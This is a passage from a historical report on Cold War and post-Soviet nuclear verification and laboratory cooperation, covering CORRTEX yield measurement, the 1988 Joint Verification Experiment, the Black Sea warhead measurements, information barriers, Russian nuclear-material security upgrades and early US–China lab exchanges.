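The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole parallel to the one that holds the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. The explosion's shock wave crushes and short-circuits more and more of the cable as it spreads through the rock. Instruments at the surface track how quickly the cable shortens, and the engineers calculate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

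American officials said the cable was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. It required advance notice and a foreign crew at every test, and it could not detect secret explosions elsewhere, which seismometers could do from far away. Most seismologists thought newer methods would reduce the seismic error to a factor of about 1.5 for large Soviet tests, and calibration could bring it close to the cable's. According to Amramina and Pilipenko, many seismologists suspected the administration of promoting the cable to delay a complete test ban.

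Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva in 1987. The two governments decided to explode one nuclear device at each country's test site, and both would measure each explosion. The United States flew a drilling rig and about 59 tonnes of cable equipment to Kazakhstan, according to captions in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site*. The Americans exploded their device, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet test followed on 14 September.

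Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, sat across from the Soviet delegation in the Nevada control room. His laboratory had chosen a device with a yield very near the limit, and he told Phippen (2020), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, that he feared exceeding the limit but feared a dud even more. The yield was "pretty close to 150 kilotons". Seismic recordings suggest that the Soviet test yielded about 112 kilotons.

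In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, Hecker explained that a clever visitor could use instruments like the cable to time events inside the host's device and learn something about its design. The working papers for the Nevada test therefore included "anti-intrusiveness measures". Negotiators also argued over the size of the canister that would surround a device and hide its details.

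After the two yields were established, Soviet and American specialists recalculated the yields of earlier tests and, according to Amramina and Pilipenko, found no Soviet test at Semipalatinsk above 150 kilotons. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site inspection and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country, and the treaty came into force that December. Both governments had written the methods into a treaty, which is much firmer evidence of use than anything known about the Soviet response to coded locks. The practical benefit was small, though, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990. Hecker thought events had made the treaty irrelevant by the time it was ratified.

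Both sides learned more than the yields. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set*, an American participant said his side had never before seen Soviet yields or Soviet geological data, which came as rock cores. The Soviet team brought a very fast oscilloscope that the experiment did not need, apparently to show it off. Troy Wade, who helped negotiate the experiment, recalled in *Interview with Troy Wade* (UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, 2004) that both delegations included intelligence agents. Hecker thought his conversations with the Soviet scientists "must have been worth millions" to American intelligence. Each government had hoped to learn some of this by admitting the other's team, and nobody has shown publicly that either side improved a weapon as a result.

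### A warhead on the Black Sea

Cochran and Velikhov next took up nuclear cruise missiles on ships, which were holding up talks on strategic arms. Nuclear and conventional versions often look the same from outside, and the two men wanted to see whether a radiation detector could tell them apart. Cochran recounts in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that Gorbachev ordered a warhead to be made available over the strenuous objections of Yuli Khariton, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory. On 5 July 1989, scientists from both countries tested seven detectors on a missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta.

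The American team placed a germanium detector on the launch tube, about 70 centimetres from the centre of the warhead. Radioactive materials emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, and this kind of detector separates the energies finely enough to identify each material. The Soviet hosts had set a ten-minute limit, which a KGB officer was there to enforce. By adding set-up and calibration periods, the Americans collected 24 minutes of data.

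A germanium detector found uranium-235 and plutonium-239, the main ingredients of nuclear weapons, in a Soviet cruise-missile warhead. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) calculated in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that the detector could probably have identified them from four metres away. Soviet helicopters carrying neutron detectors detected the plutonium from about 70 metres. Heavy shielding could have hidden the warhead from the germanium detector, though inspectors might have noticed the shielding.

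Some months later, staff at the institute that had built the helicopter system revealed some of the Soviet Union's own spying when they told Cochran that the system had been used to count warheads on American ships.

How much the gamma rays revealed about the warhead is disputed. Fetter and colleagues built models of the warhead and adjusted the thickness of each part to match the data. Plutonium masses from 3 to 6 kilograms all gave a match, because a change in one part could offset a change in another. They concluded that a short measurement from a few positions would not expose sensitive details. The data did show that the uranium had come from used reactor fuel, and allowed a rough estimate of the plutonium's composition.

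Scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California then took a different approach, searching a library of American warhead designs for the one that best matched the Soviet data. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon that used highly enriched uranium. He thought this harmless, but the Russian weapons laboratories rejected his view that such measurements revealed nothing sensitive. Livermore's method suggests that their concern was reasonable, since a rival with many designs of its own can learn more from the same data than an outsider can.

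Neither government adopted the detectors for checking ships. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, turned down Cochran's suggestion that both navies store their short-range nuclear weapons ashore, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Two years later both presidents promised to remove such weapons from surface ships anyway, without inspections.

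### Information barriers

Fetter and colleagues had suggested protecting warhead secrets with a detector that recorded only a few narrow bands of energy. An information barrier goes further and gives the inspector no measurements. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The initiative was meant to let international inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons while the plutonium's shape and exact composition were still secret.

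A typical inspection would go as follows:

1. The parties agree what counts as a "yes". They might require that plutonium is present, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, which is typical of weapons material, and that the mass is above a set minimum.
2. The inspector tries the equipment on ordinary radioactive samples, some of which should pass and some fail.
3. The host puts a sealed container into a shielded enclosure that lets no signals out.
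4. Detectors inside measure gamma rays and neutrons, and a computer inside works out the composition and mass.
5. The computer compares these figures with the agreed limits and switches on a green or a red light for each.
6. The equipment erases the measurements before anybody opens the enclosure.

Fetter and colleagues estimated that the plutonium in the *Slava* warhead was about 4 per cent plutonium-240 and 96 per cent plutonium-239, a ratio of 0.04. With a minimum mass of 2 kilograms, all three lights would be green, and the inspector would learn neither the ratio nor the mass. But an inspector who could repeat the test with minimums of 3, 4 and 5 kilograms would soon narrow down the mass, much as yes-or-no answers guided French warhead designers. The parties therefore have to fix the limits beforehand.

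It is harder for both sides to trust the equipment. If the inspector's country builds it, the host has to worry about a hidden memory or transmitter. If the host builds it, the inspector has to worry that a secret switch might make it show a pass whatever it measures. The inspector would like to take the machine home afterwards and dismantle it, but the host will refuse because traces of the secret measurements might remain inside. Researchers who want to verify claims about a rival's AI systems face a similar problem.

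The host can partly solve this by supplying several identical machines and letting the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Suppose the inspector uses one of ten machines and dismantles four others. The host has the best chance of cheating undetected if it alters two. The probability that an altered machine is in use and all four dismantled ones are clean is then 2/10 × 70/126, or about 11 per cent. The inspector has a two in three chance of finding an altered machine. Random choice doesn't protect against a flaw that every machine shares, or one hidden inside a chip, so designers prefer simple electronics that both sides can examine.

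Even a machine that has not been tampered with checks only the agreed properties. Three green lights show that the container holds enough weapons-grade plutonium, but the host could have put the plutonium there without dismantling a warhead.

In August 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that measured a real weapon component behind a barrier. The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without either country placing any weapons material under the new inspections. But the technique had reached Russian scientists at Sarov, the laboratory Khariton had once led, who built their own version and demonstrated it to Americans in 2009. The two governments had still not decided to use it.

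### What the participants made of it

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, later said that the main result of the 1988 experiment was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. He valued this above the monitoring methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of another Soviet weapons laboratory, also thought it mattered most that the two sides had come to see each other as people.

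Hecker often tells of a steakhouse dinner after the Nevada test where somebody proposed that the two sides move on from verification to joint science. In his 2001 interview he attributed the proposal to a Livermore scientist, but in 2020 he told Phippen that it came from a Russian. The discrepancy is minor, but much of the evidence for the value of these contacts consists of similar recollections by people who went on to build careers on such contacts.

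The contacts took time to lead to cooperation. When Soviet scientists signalled in 1990 that they would welcome a visit from the American laboratory directors, Hecker asked the Department of Energy for permission but did not get it. Officials became interested only as the Soviet Union fell apart and they began to worry about its weapons and nuclear material. By then, the scientists already knew whom to contact. Mikhailov asked Washington for help with weapon safety in November 1991 and became Russia's minister of atomic energy the following March. American and Russian laboratories began joint work that lasted until 2014.

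This sequence only partly fits Ding's theory. He expects trust to grow through years of work on less sensitive matters, but most of the weapons scientists who met in Nevada had never worked together before. They came to trust each other after Gorbachev and Reagan sent them there. The private seismic project had shown two years earlier that such visits were possible, but the Americans who ran it came mostly from universities rather than the weapons laboratories.

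## American and Russian weapons laboratories, 1992 to 2014

When the Soviet Union collapsed, it left behind tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of tonnes of material for making more. Matthew Bunn (2016) pointed out in Physics Today that Soviet planners had designed the security system mainly to keep out American spies. It was much less suited to stopping an unpaid employee from stealing uranium.

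American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on securing nuclear material for about two decades, though their first joint contract was for experiments on magnetic fields. By 2005 the United States had spent more than a billion dollars on securing the material, roughly ten times what it had spent on helping Pakistan with nuclear security.

### Basic science first

In December 1991 Hecker, who still ran Los Alamos, persuaded the US energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins, that joint research would give Soviet weapons scientists a reason not to sell their skills abroad. Within three months the heads of the main laboratories had visited each other. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge recounts in *Striking a Balance* (2005) that Watkins approved only pure science, because diplomats were already trying to negotiate over nuclear security. His department gave the scientists no money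 for the work.

The contract of October 1992 paired Los Alamos with VNIIEF, the institute in the closed city of Sarov that had built the first Soviet bomb, to study pulsed power, the production of very short and very strong bursts of electrical energy. In one kind of generator, explosives crush a metal tube with a magnetic field trapped inside it, which squeezes the field into a smaller area and strengthens it. In the ideal case, the field's strength rises with the inverse square of the tube's radius, so crushing the tube to a tenth of its radius makes the field 100 times stronger.

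Scientists in both countries hoped to use very strong magnetic fields for controlled fusion, and they had read each other's papers for decades. *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996) reports that Max Fowler of Los Alamos first heard of Alexander Pavlovskii of Sarov in 1965 but did not meet him until 1982. In 1989 Pavlovskii proposed a joint programme in a letter that Fowler had no way of answering. The subject suited a first contract because it involved people central to both weapons programmes, but much of the research was already published in journals.

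The diplomats had a harder time. Congress had set aside $400 million under the Nunn-Lugar programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, including about $10 million for guarding, tracking and measuring nuclear material (MPC&A). Several agencies had to approve the American negotiators' talking points, and the negotiators managed about one significant exchange with the Russians every few months. In September 1993 the two sides agreed on a model upgrade at a fuel factory in Elektrostal, covering a production line for low-enriched uranium, which is almost useless for making bombs. The factory also held thousands of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but the Russian negotiators repeatedly refused to include it.

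In April 1994 a new undersecretary of energy, Charles Curtis, told Hecker that the laboratories could try. The scientists at Sarov got Moscow's approval over a weekend, and Hecker signed six contracts there within six weeks. By the end of the year the laboratories had spent less than $2 million, and the scientists had nearly finished a model system at Building 116 of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. Until then, only a decrepit chain-link fence and an unarmed night watchman had protected the building's highly enriched uranium.

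The Kurchatov Institute was an easier partner than most because it did not answer to Minatom, the Russian atomic energy ministry. But work began just as quickly at VNIIEF, which did answer to Minatom. Seeing the finished building also persuaded people whom the negotiators could not. Experts from all over Russia came to see it in February 1995. Mikhailov, by then the minister, moved the display to his office and showed it to hundreds of officials.

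### How an upgrade works

An upgrade started with a vulnerability assessment, in which American and Russian specialists worked out what a building held, who might try to steal it and how. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 2001 that the new systems were meant to stop a single employee or a small group of criminals. The systems were less strict than American ones, and the Department of Energy wanted to reduce the risk as quickly as possible.

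The next step was to install barriers and sensors. A steel door only delays a thief, which is useless unless somebody knows the thief is there. Suppose a thief needs two minutes to get from the fence to the building, six to break into the vault and three to escape, while the guards need eight minutes to arrive. A sensor on the fence gives the guards eleven minutes, but an alarm that sounds when the vault opens gives them only three. An employee with a key can pass this equipment without suspicion, so sites also need radiation monitors at the exits and rules against working alone with the material.

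Staff then have to establish how much material they have. They weigh the containers, identify the contents from the gamma rays and neutrons they give off, and attach seals. After that they can check their records with a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant begins the month with 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, receives 40 and ships 35, it should have 505. If the staff measure 503, they cannot account for 2 kilograms. Measurement error may explain the difference if their measurements could be wrong by 3 kilograms, but if they are accurate to within half a kilogram, somebody needs to investigate.

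Finally, local staff learned to run the equipment and keep the records, which was the hardest part to pass on. The US National Research Council, which Talmadge quotes, found in 1999 that Russia had made considerable progress with physical protection but little with accounting, which was still primitive at almost all sites. Maintenance was also a serious problem. Contractors can put up a fence without changing how anybody works, but accounting requires people to measure carefully and report awkward results every month. Accounting is closer to the laboratory habits that Collins studied.

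### What the auditors found

Annual American funding for this work rose from just over $40 million in 1995 to more than $170 million in 2001. The Department of Energy had identified 332 buildings in Russia and other former Soviet states that needed new security systems. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) counted 113 that had them by February 2000, most of which held only small amounts of weapons-usable material. In 2001, another GAO report under the same title found that the department was improving the security of 192 tonnes of this material. It could not work on several hundred tonnes more because Russian officials feared exposing secrets at the sites.

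Later figures looked better, partly because of how the department counted. In 2007 GAO noted that the department called a building "secured" after limited upgrades, even if it planned further work there. Russia still refused access to two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material. A few years later GAO found that protection against insiders was unfinished at some sites. It also doubted that Russia would take over all the maintenance by January 2013, as American law required.

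According to American records that HSToday described, Russian sites had generally become better at maintaining their systems by the time cooperation ended in 2014, though concerns remained. There is good evidence that Russia received and used the equipment during the programme, but much less about what happened to it afterwards. GAO's 2020 report, also titled *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found that little was known about security at the sites or how far Russia had maintained the improvements the United States paid for.

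### The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange

Russian specialists first raised the safety of the warheads themselves in December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting at Los Alamos. They said that dismantlement was going to plan but that some cooperation might help. *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) collects the participants' accounts of what followed. While the laboratories waited for an answer from Washington, Roger Hagengruber, a vice-president of Sandia, set up a $1 million account from Sandia's weapons budget. David Nokes, who led the effort, recalled that "no one in Washington was willing to say no". By the end of September 1993 the American laboratories were running 40 projects with Russian colleagues, worth $500,000 in total.

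The governments signed a formal agreement in December 1994, and it came into force the following June. The *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) covered three subjects:

- the safety and security of warheads and their materials during dismantlement
- the protection of warheads and their components "through external means"
- what published material gives away about warhead design, and what criteria to apply to publishing more

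The United States and Russia would decide together what to keep from everyone else. Participants could exchange only unclassified information, but if one side marked its information as sensitive, the other needed consent to pass it on. A steering committee of officials from both countries' energy and defence departments approved the programme by consensus. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF said that the exchange dealt largely with information that the two countries would share with each other but not with the rest of the world.

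The wording left little room for discussing locks or safety devices inside a working warhead. Although their scientists knew each other well, the Americans and Russians mostly discussed containers, vehicles, accidents and dismantlement. Years of ties helped them share complex security systems but did not lead them to discuss the inside of the warhead, which limits what the case can show for Ding's theory.

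One of the most useful techniques to pass was using a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve high explosive that had stuck to other warhead parts. Specialists from Livermore explained it at a workshop in Sarov in June 2000, and the Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift". The workshop was the first formal exchange on the dismantlement concerns that the Russians had raised seven and a half years earlier. A chemist could have sent the name of the solvent in a letter, but somebody first had to be willing to discuss the problem. Scientists may therefore need ties even to share a simple technique if the recipient has to reveal a weakness before anyone can suggest a remedy.

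### TOBOS and the warhead database

The TOBOS project tested a way of monitoring warheads in their containers during storage and transport. Its starting point was AMIS, a system that Russian weapons institutes and companies had designed. Sandia was developing its own system, T-1, for much the same purpose. VNIIA, a Moscow institute that did similar work to Sandia's, tested a T-1, and Sandia tested an AMIS. Both systems worked and turned out to do similar things.

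Under TOBOS, the partners then tested versions of AMIS for storage sites, road vehicles and trains at a Russian defence ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg. The ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looks after Russia's warheads, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency took part. Greg Mann of Sandia remembered the two laboratories establishing AMIS jointly, while Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA stressed that the design was Russian. Sviridov described joint experiments and testing, but neither man mentioned exchanging designs or software.

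With this arrangement, each side could learn whether its system worked and did not have to depend on a rival's equipment. The arrangement also seems to have outlasted the TOBOS project, since Sviridov said that work on introducing some of the technologies continued afterwards at defence ministry facilities.

In a separate programme, the Pentagon supplied the 12th Main Directorate with a computer system for tracking its warheads. The Russians worried about the American software, much as Pakistani officials had worried about a hidden "kill switch" in American locks. According to an American participant's account for the Stimson Center, the Pentagon flew Russian experts to California to read the code of the system's Oracle database in a secure room, where they could not bring electronics, pens or paper. The Russian ministry x-rayed the hardware, and the Americans paid for shielding in the walls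 so that nobody, including themselves, could pick up signals from the computers.

The system covered 42 sites and cost the United States about $115 million. Previously, storage sites had faxed their records to headquarters, and the directorate estimated that a complete audit would take two or three weeks. It later told the Americans that it could do one in a couple of hours. They could not verify this because they could not enter the Moscow command centre after it was built.

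Pentagon officials also worried about leakage. When the programme expanded to missile bases, they wanted assurance that the system would not help Russia manage warheads deployed on missiles. A database that helps a commander find a stolen warhead could also help him organise his forces. The Russian ministry promised that the system would cover only stored warheads, but the Americans had no way to check which warheads were in the database.

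### Talmadge's argument

Talmadge set out to explain why work on nuclear material went quickly until about 1997 and then slowed, even though funding kept rising. She argues that cooperation works best when officials set the goals, find the money and provide political cover, while scientists plan the projects with their foreign counterparts and carry them out. In her view, both governments upset this balance.

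In the mid-1990s two programmes ran side by side, one run by the laboratories and the other by officials. By the end of 1996 the laboratories had begun work at nine sites, all with moderate or large amounts of dangerous material. The officials' programme reached 17 sites, but most were small civilian ones, such as research institutes and a university. Russian laws barred foreigners from certain buildings, so the laboratories accepted "assurances" instead, which could include signed certificates, technical reports, photographs and videotapes of the installed equipment. In the winter of 1997–98 the two governments agreed in writing to use this method at the four plants where Russia assembled and dismantled warheads.

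The Department of Energy merged the two programmes in 1997 and pushed laboratory staff out of the leading positions. Hecker told Talmadge that the laboratories had gone in two years from being "the brains of the program to being the hands". In 1998 the department issued standard guidelines without consulting any Russians, and applied them to projects already under way. In 1999 it demanded physical access to the most sensitive sites and refused to sign new contracts there without it. Work at the four assembly plants never began under the agreement.

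For contrast, she turns to the Russian navy, whose programme stayed small and kept the same people. Four Americans from four laboratories worked through the Kurchatov Institute, and the Russians insisted on keeping them. The work was also very quiet. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, quotes its American leader as saying that his team could not discuss it even with colleagues at their own laboratories. The access figures for January 2001 are striking:

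| Type of Russian site | Share of buildings that American teams could not enter |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons laboratories | 73% |
| Civilian sites | 12% |
| Naval nuclear fuel sites | 0% |

By then the naval programme had started upgrades at every relevant fuel site, and during 2001 it reached 41 of 42 weapon sites. From 1996 to 1999 the programme had received less than a tenth of American spending on nuclear material security.

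The two countries may instead have done the easy work first and then run into the hard part. Talmadge replies that the laboratories began at some of the most sensitive places in Russia. This is true of the sites but less clearly of the buildings, as the 73 per cent figure shows. Her tables also record where work began, not where it was finished. The laboratories succeeded at the assembly plants only on paper, so the hardest places may still have been to come.

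Russia was changing too. Mikhailov resigned in 1998, and Vladimir Putin took over the FSB, the security service, which then placed more of its former officers in Minatom and tightened control of visits. These changes came within about a year of the American ones, so their effects are hard to separate. The naval programme helps a little to separate them, since it continued under the same Russian government. But the navy had a single command that wanted the work, a trusted Russian intermediary and the support of a strong American senator. Better management in Washington could not have given every Minatom plant those advantages.

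American officials also had reasonable grounds for taking control. They thought the laboratories chose projects haphazardly, sometimes to build goodwill or promote their own products, and they feared that one bad audit would end the programme. Photographs can show that a sensor has been installed, but not that anyone switches it on. Talmadge accepts that a programme of this size needed central coordination, and objects mainly to how much control officials took.

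Events after her article count against a strong version of her argument. In 2005 the American and Russian presidents agreed on security upgrades at 25 missile bases, and Defense Daily's *Security Upgrades Completed For 25 Russian Nuclear Warhead Sites* reported that the United States had completed them all. By 2007 the two American departments involved had improved security at 62 warhead sites and planned to help 35 more. Cooperation directed by governments could evidently move quickly when both leaders wanted a result.

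The decline of the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange fits Talmadge's account better, though it too had several causes. Participants from Sandia told Hecker that new money around 2000 brought in more laboratories, more federal oversight and subjects closer to arms control. Vorontsova agreed that the programme had strayed from its purpose, but said it had largely achieved its aims from the 1990s. A Russian colleague recalled politicians telling his institute in 2003 to sign no new contracts. The agreement lapsed in 2005. The two sides then spent years discussing liability and intellectual property, and Sandia had ended its part by 2009. Most of the people who blame the officials worked for the laboratories that lost control, and Talmadge relied on many similar witnesses.

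### What scientific capability moved

American scientists learned about pulsed power from Soviet work before the two countries' laboratories cooperated. In the early 1980s Los Alamos copied one of Pavlovskii's generators from his published papers. Fowler recalled that the copy did better than the papers described in one respect, but worse in the one that interested him. As with the lasers Collins studied, the papers contained only part of what the builders needed.

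The joint experiments brought together the specialists who had built these machines. Los Alamos and VNIIEF went on to produce more than 400 papers and conference presentations, on subjects including magnetic fields, plutonium and computer modelling. That total shows that the partnership was productive and that both governments were willing to publish much of its work, but it doesn't measure how much any of the work helped a weapons designer or what people learned in conversation.

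Lev Ryabev, a former deputy minister of atomic energy, told Hecker that the joint research had produced nothing Russia could apply directly to its warheads. But he said it had deepened understanding of the underlying physics and had a positive effect on the scientists who looked after the warheads. This is a modest form of capability leakage, and Washington had partly intended it. A 1996 presidential directive aimed partly to sustain the competence of the scientists responsible for both countries' stockpiles. Both governments were preparing to give up nuclear tests, and each wanted the other to be confident enough in its old weapons to stop testing.

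American officials were willing to share physics and support Russian scientists, but they would not supply computers that would have sped up Russian weapons calculations. Mikhailov left a meeting with the energy secretary believing that Russia would get modern high-speed computers, which weapons designers use to simulate explosions. The State and Commerce Departments blocked the sale, and the Russians resented it for years.

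### Hecker's claim of success

In *Epilogue*, the closing chapter of a collection of participants' memoirs, Hecker argues that none of the West's fears about the Russian complex came true. Russia had no serious nuclear accident and lost very little material, and there were "no nuclear weapons stolen, sold, or diverted". He believes that the laboratories' cooperation was critical to this, and that neither side compromised its secrets.

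Nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme, and a record free of disasters is weak evidence that it worked when disasters are rare anyway. Suppose Russia without the programme would have had a 3 per cent chance of a catastrophic theft each year. Its chance of going 22 years without one would be 0.97²², or about 51 per cent. If the programme halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to 0.985²², or about 72 per cent. Going 22 years without a catastrophic theft is then only about 1.4 times as likely with the programme as without it.

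The timing also complicates Hecker's claim. Talmadge wrote in 2005 that the two countries had adequately secured less than half of the vulnerable material in the former Soviet Union. If the rest caused no disaster during those 13 years, part of the reason must have been luck, Russian guards or a shortage of capable thieves. Individual buildings provide better evidence. Bomb material at Building 116 had been behind a broken fence, but by the end of 1994 it had a modern security system, which the Russians had shown no sign of installing that quickly on their own.

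Russia's weakness made these exchanges easier. The government was too disorganised to watch its scientists closely, which left Mikhailov free to approve visits that a stronger state might have forbidden. Yuri Barmakov, the director of VNIIA, admitted that curiosity and money both motivated his institute at first, and that even small contracts helped a great deal. Once the institute's finances improved, it became more interested in the science, just as the American side was becoming less active.

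Weakness was only part of the explanation. Soviet scientists had proposed joint work in 1989, before the crisis and the collapse of their state, and VNIIEF paid for some of the warhead safety projects itself. But the crisis probably explains why Russia let foreigners into so many secret sites. A rival with a solvent weapons complex and a confident security service might accept scientific exchanges but refuse such visits.

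### The end of contact

The programme was already shrinking when Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, and the agreement behind the Pentagon's work had expired in 2013. After February 2014, both governments stopped authorising meetings between their weapons scientists and kept them from attending each other's conferences. The United States was still willing to work on security but withheld approval for projects in science and nuclear energy. Those were the projects Russia wanted, and it no longer wanted help with security in its own complex. The laboratories had once used science to make security work acceptable, but each government now treated the projects the other wanted as concessions.

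Russia told the United States that it would not extend most of the joint security projects beyond 31 December 2014, according to the Stanley Foundation. Roth reports that in 2015 Hecker's two Russian co-editors, both former laboratory directors, told him they could no longer publish a joint book of participants' memoirs because of political circumstances. In 2016 Russia suspended or ended three further nuclear agreements, including one on disposing of plutonium, though little practical work was going on under them by then.

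American staff have not been able to inspect the upgraded sites since. In *Future Nonprolieration Partnerships With Russia Will be Different, if Any Exist*, ExchangeMonitor (2020) reported that GAO expected any new cooperation to consist mainly of training and sharing information. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made even this limited cooperation much harder to arrange.

The personal ties are also disappearing. Nokes and Paul White of Los Alamos wrote in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* that some of the people who had built the warhead safety exchange had retired and others had died. Without the exchange, younger specialists were not getting to know their counterparts. If one country again needs to ask the other about a damaged warhead, its specialists may have the old papers but not know whom to call.

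## American and Chinese nuclear laboratories, 1978 to 2026

In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories tried to set up a programme with China like the one they had with Russia. As in Russia, security at Chinese nuclear sites was poor, but the Chinese state was stable and its scientists were still testing new warheads. The formal programme produced some workshops, a bilingual primer and one joint demonstration before a spying scandal ended it in 1999. Civilian cooperation began earlier, continued after the scandal and achieved more.

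### Visits and safeguards training

Chinese scientists began touring American laboratories in 1972, after President Nixon's visit to Beijing. In July 1978 a delegation of twelve spent two days at Los Alamos, mainly to learn about nuclear physics, fusion and lasers. One of them, Yang Fujia of Fudan University in Shanghai, gave a talk on analysing a 2,500-year-old sword with a proton beam. According to Hecker, Yang became the main link between Los Alamos and China's weapons programme. He had befriended a Los Alamos physicist when both were young researchers in Copenhagen, and he was close to the founders of the Chinese bomb programme. Few people knew of his work at the Lop Nur test site until his obituary appeared in 2022.

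Yang arranged Agnew's visit to Lop Nur. The Chinese asked Agnew many questions about American weapons, and he said he told them very little. He took home pieces of rock from the site for Los Alamos to analyse. The samples may have helped the Americans estimate the size of Chinese tests, since uncertainty about the rock at Soviet sites had made Soviet tests hard to measure.

In 1981 a Chinese vice-premier, Fang Yi, asked the Los Alamos physicist Louis Rosen how China could catch up with Western science. Rosen advised him to send hundreds of China's brightest young scientists abroad every year, each for at least a year, to see how research worked there. Fang asked whether Los Alamos would take some of them. Rosen persuaded Washington to agree, and Chinese physicists began working at the basic-research accelerator he ran.

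Safeguards training began in 1984, the year China, by Hecker's account, joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chinese specialists took American courses on keeping national accounts of nuclear material and on measuring it without opening or destroying the sample. By July 1994, five of them had completed long stays at American laboratories. Hecker credits this group with laying the foundation of China's safeguards system and starting material accounting at its two nuclear power stations, Qinshan and Daya Bay.

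After ten years of courses and visits, China had people who knew how to protect nuclear material, but the institute where they worked had hardly begun to do it. This was the China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE), a civilian research institute near Beijing, and the group's leader, Sun Zuxun, became its president. When Hecker toured CIAE in March 1994, he found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

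### The programme approved in 1994

Hecker had gone to China to see whether its weapons complex had the same security problems as Russia's. In May 1994 Los Alamos drafted a paper for the Department of Energy proposing cooperation. In July Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, formally approved contacts between the three American weapons laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. The main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads.

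According to the assessment in the Los Alamos paper, China relied on careful handling rather than safe design to prevent warhead accidents. Its warheads did not seem to be "one-point safe", a term for designs in which an accidental detonation at any single point in the explosive would produce no significant nuclear yield. They also apparently lacked insensitive explosives, which American designers used because fire or impact is less likely to set them off.

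In October Hecker took four colleagues to CAEP's headquarters in Mianyang, in south-western China. Their hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before China signed a test ban. Hecker later learned that China had carried out a test that week. He reports, citing a history by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, that the test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives in its last test, in July 1996. The same series of tests therefore made Chinese warheads both safer and more capable, so American officials had good reason to be wary of discussing warhead safety.

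The Chinese proposed joint work on lasers, fusion, shock waves, accelerators, computing and safeguards. Hecker recommended starting with basic science to build trust, as the laboratories had done in Russia, and also wanted to include weapon safety. The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguards. These subjects were a small part of CAEP's work. Hu Side, who ran CAEP in 1994, told Hecker ten years later that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear material or related matters.

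Yang had advised Hecker to come either as a scientist or as an official, with "no mixing", because CAEP's director could approve scientific visits himself but official ones had to go through the government. Washington mixed the two anyway. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford critique of the congressional report that ended the programme, describe several layers of control:

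- A group of officials from the White House and four government agencies approved every topic in advance.
- The laboratories checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and kept them out of classified areas, except for courtesy calls at the director's office.
- American travellers moved as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese. Livermore's counterintelligence staff questioned its travellers when they returned.
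- The American embassy in Beijing had to agree to each visit.

These rules made it harder to leak a secret but left little room for the long, informal contact through which Collins's physicists had learned from each other. At its peak the programme funded the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each laboratory. Each country covered its own costs, so Chinese institutes, unlike Russian ones, had no financial reason to take part.

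*The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle 1998), an account by Sandia's project manager, describes a workshop the Americans held in Beijing in August 1997 on how weapons scientists help a government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One CAEP representative concluded that "the government has to listen to us" because his colleagues knew which technologies were critical. China issued new export rules that same week, too soon for the workshop to have influenced them, but the workshop may have helped CAEP claim a part in applying them.

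Two Chinese institutes turned down a joint experiment to record the seismic signals of mining explosions in both countries. CAEP said the subject was outside its work. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests feared that the data would help others work out the yields of past tests. The fear was reasonable, given what American seismologists had learned from measurements near the Soviet test site.

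### The 1998 demonstration

The main project was a demonstration at CIAE of how to guard, track and measure nuclear material (MPC&A). Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia agreed on the specifications together, then fitted out a vault-like room containing nuclear material. The Americans supplied sensors, accounting software and a computer that displayed entries and alarms. The Chinese supplied the room, the material and most of the measuring equipment.

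This equipment included two kinds of neutron counter. Some plutonium atoms split on their own and release several neutrons at once. A coincidence counter picks out neutrons that arrive almost together from the background, and the rate of these arrivals shows how much plutonium is present. Uranium gives off too few neutrons for this to work well, so an "active" counter fires neutrons into the sample to make some of its atoms split.

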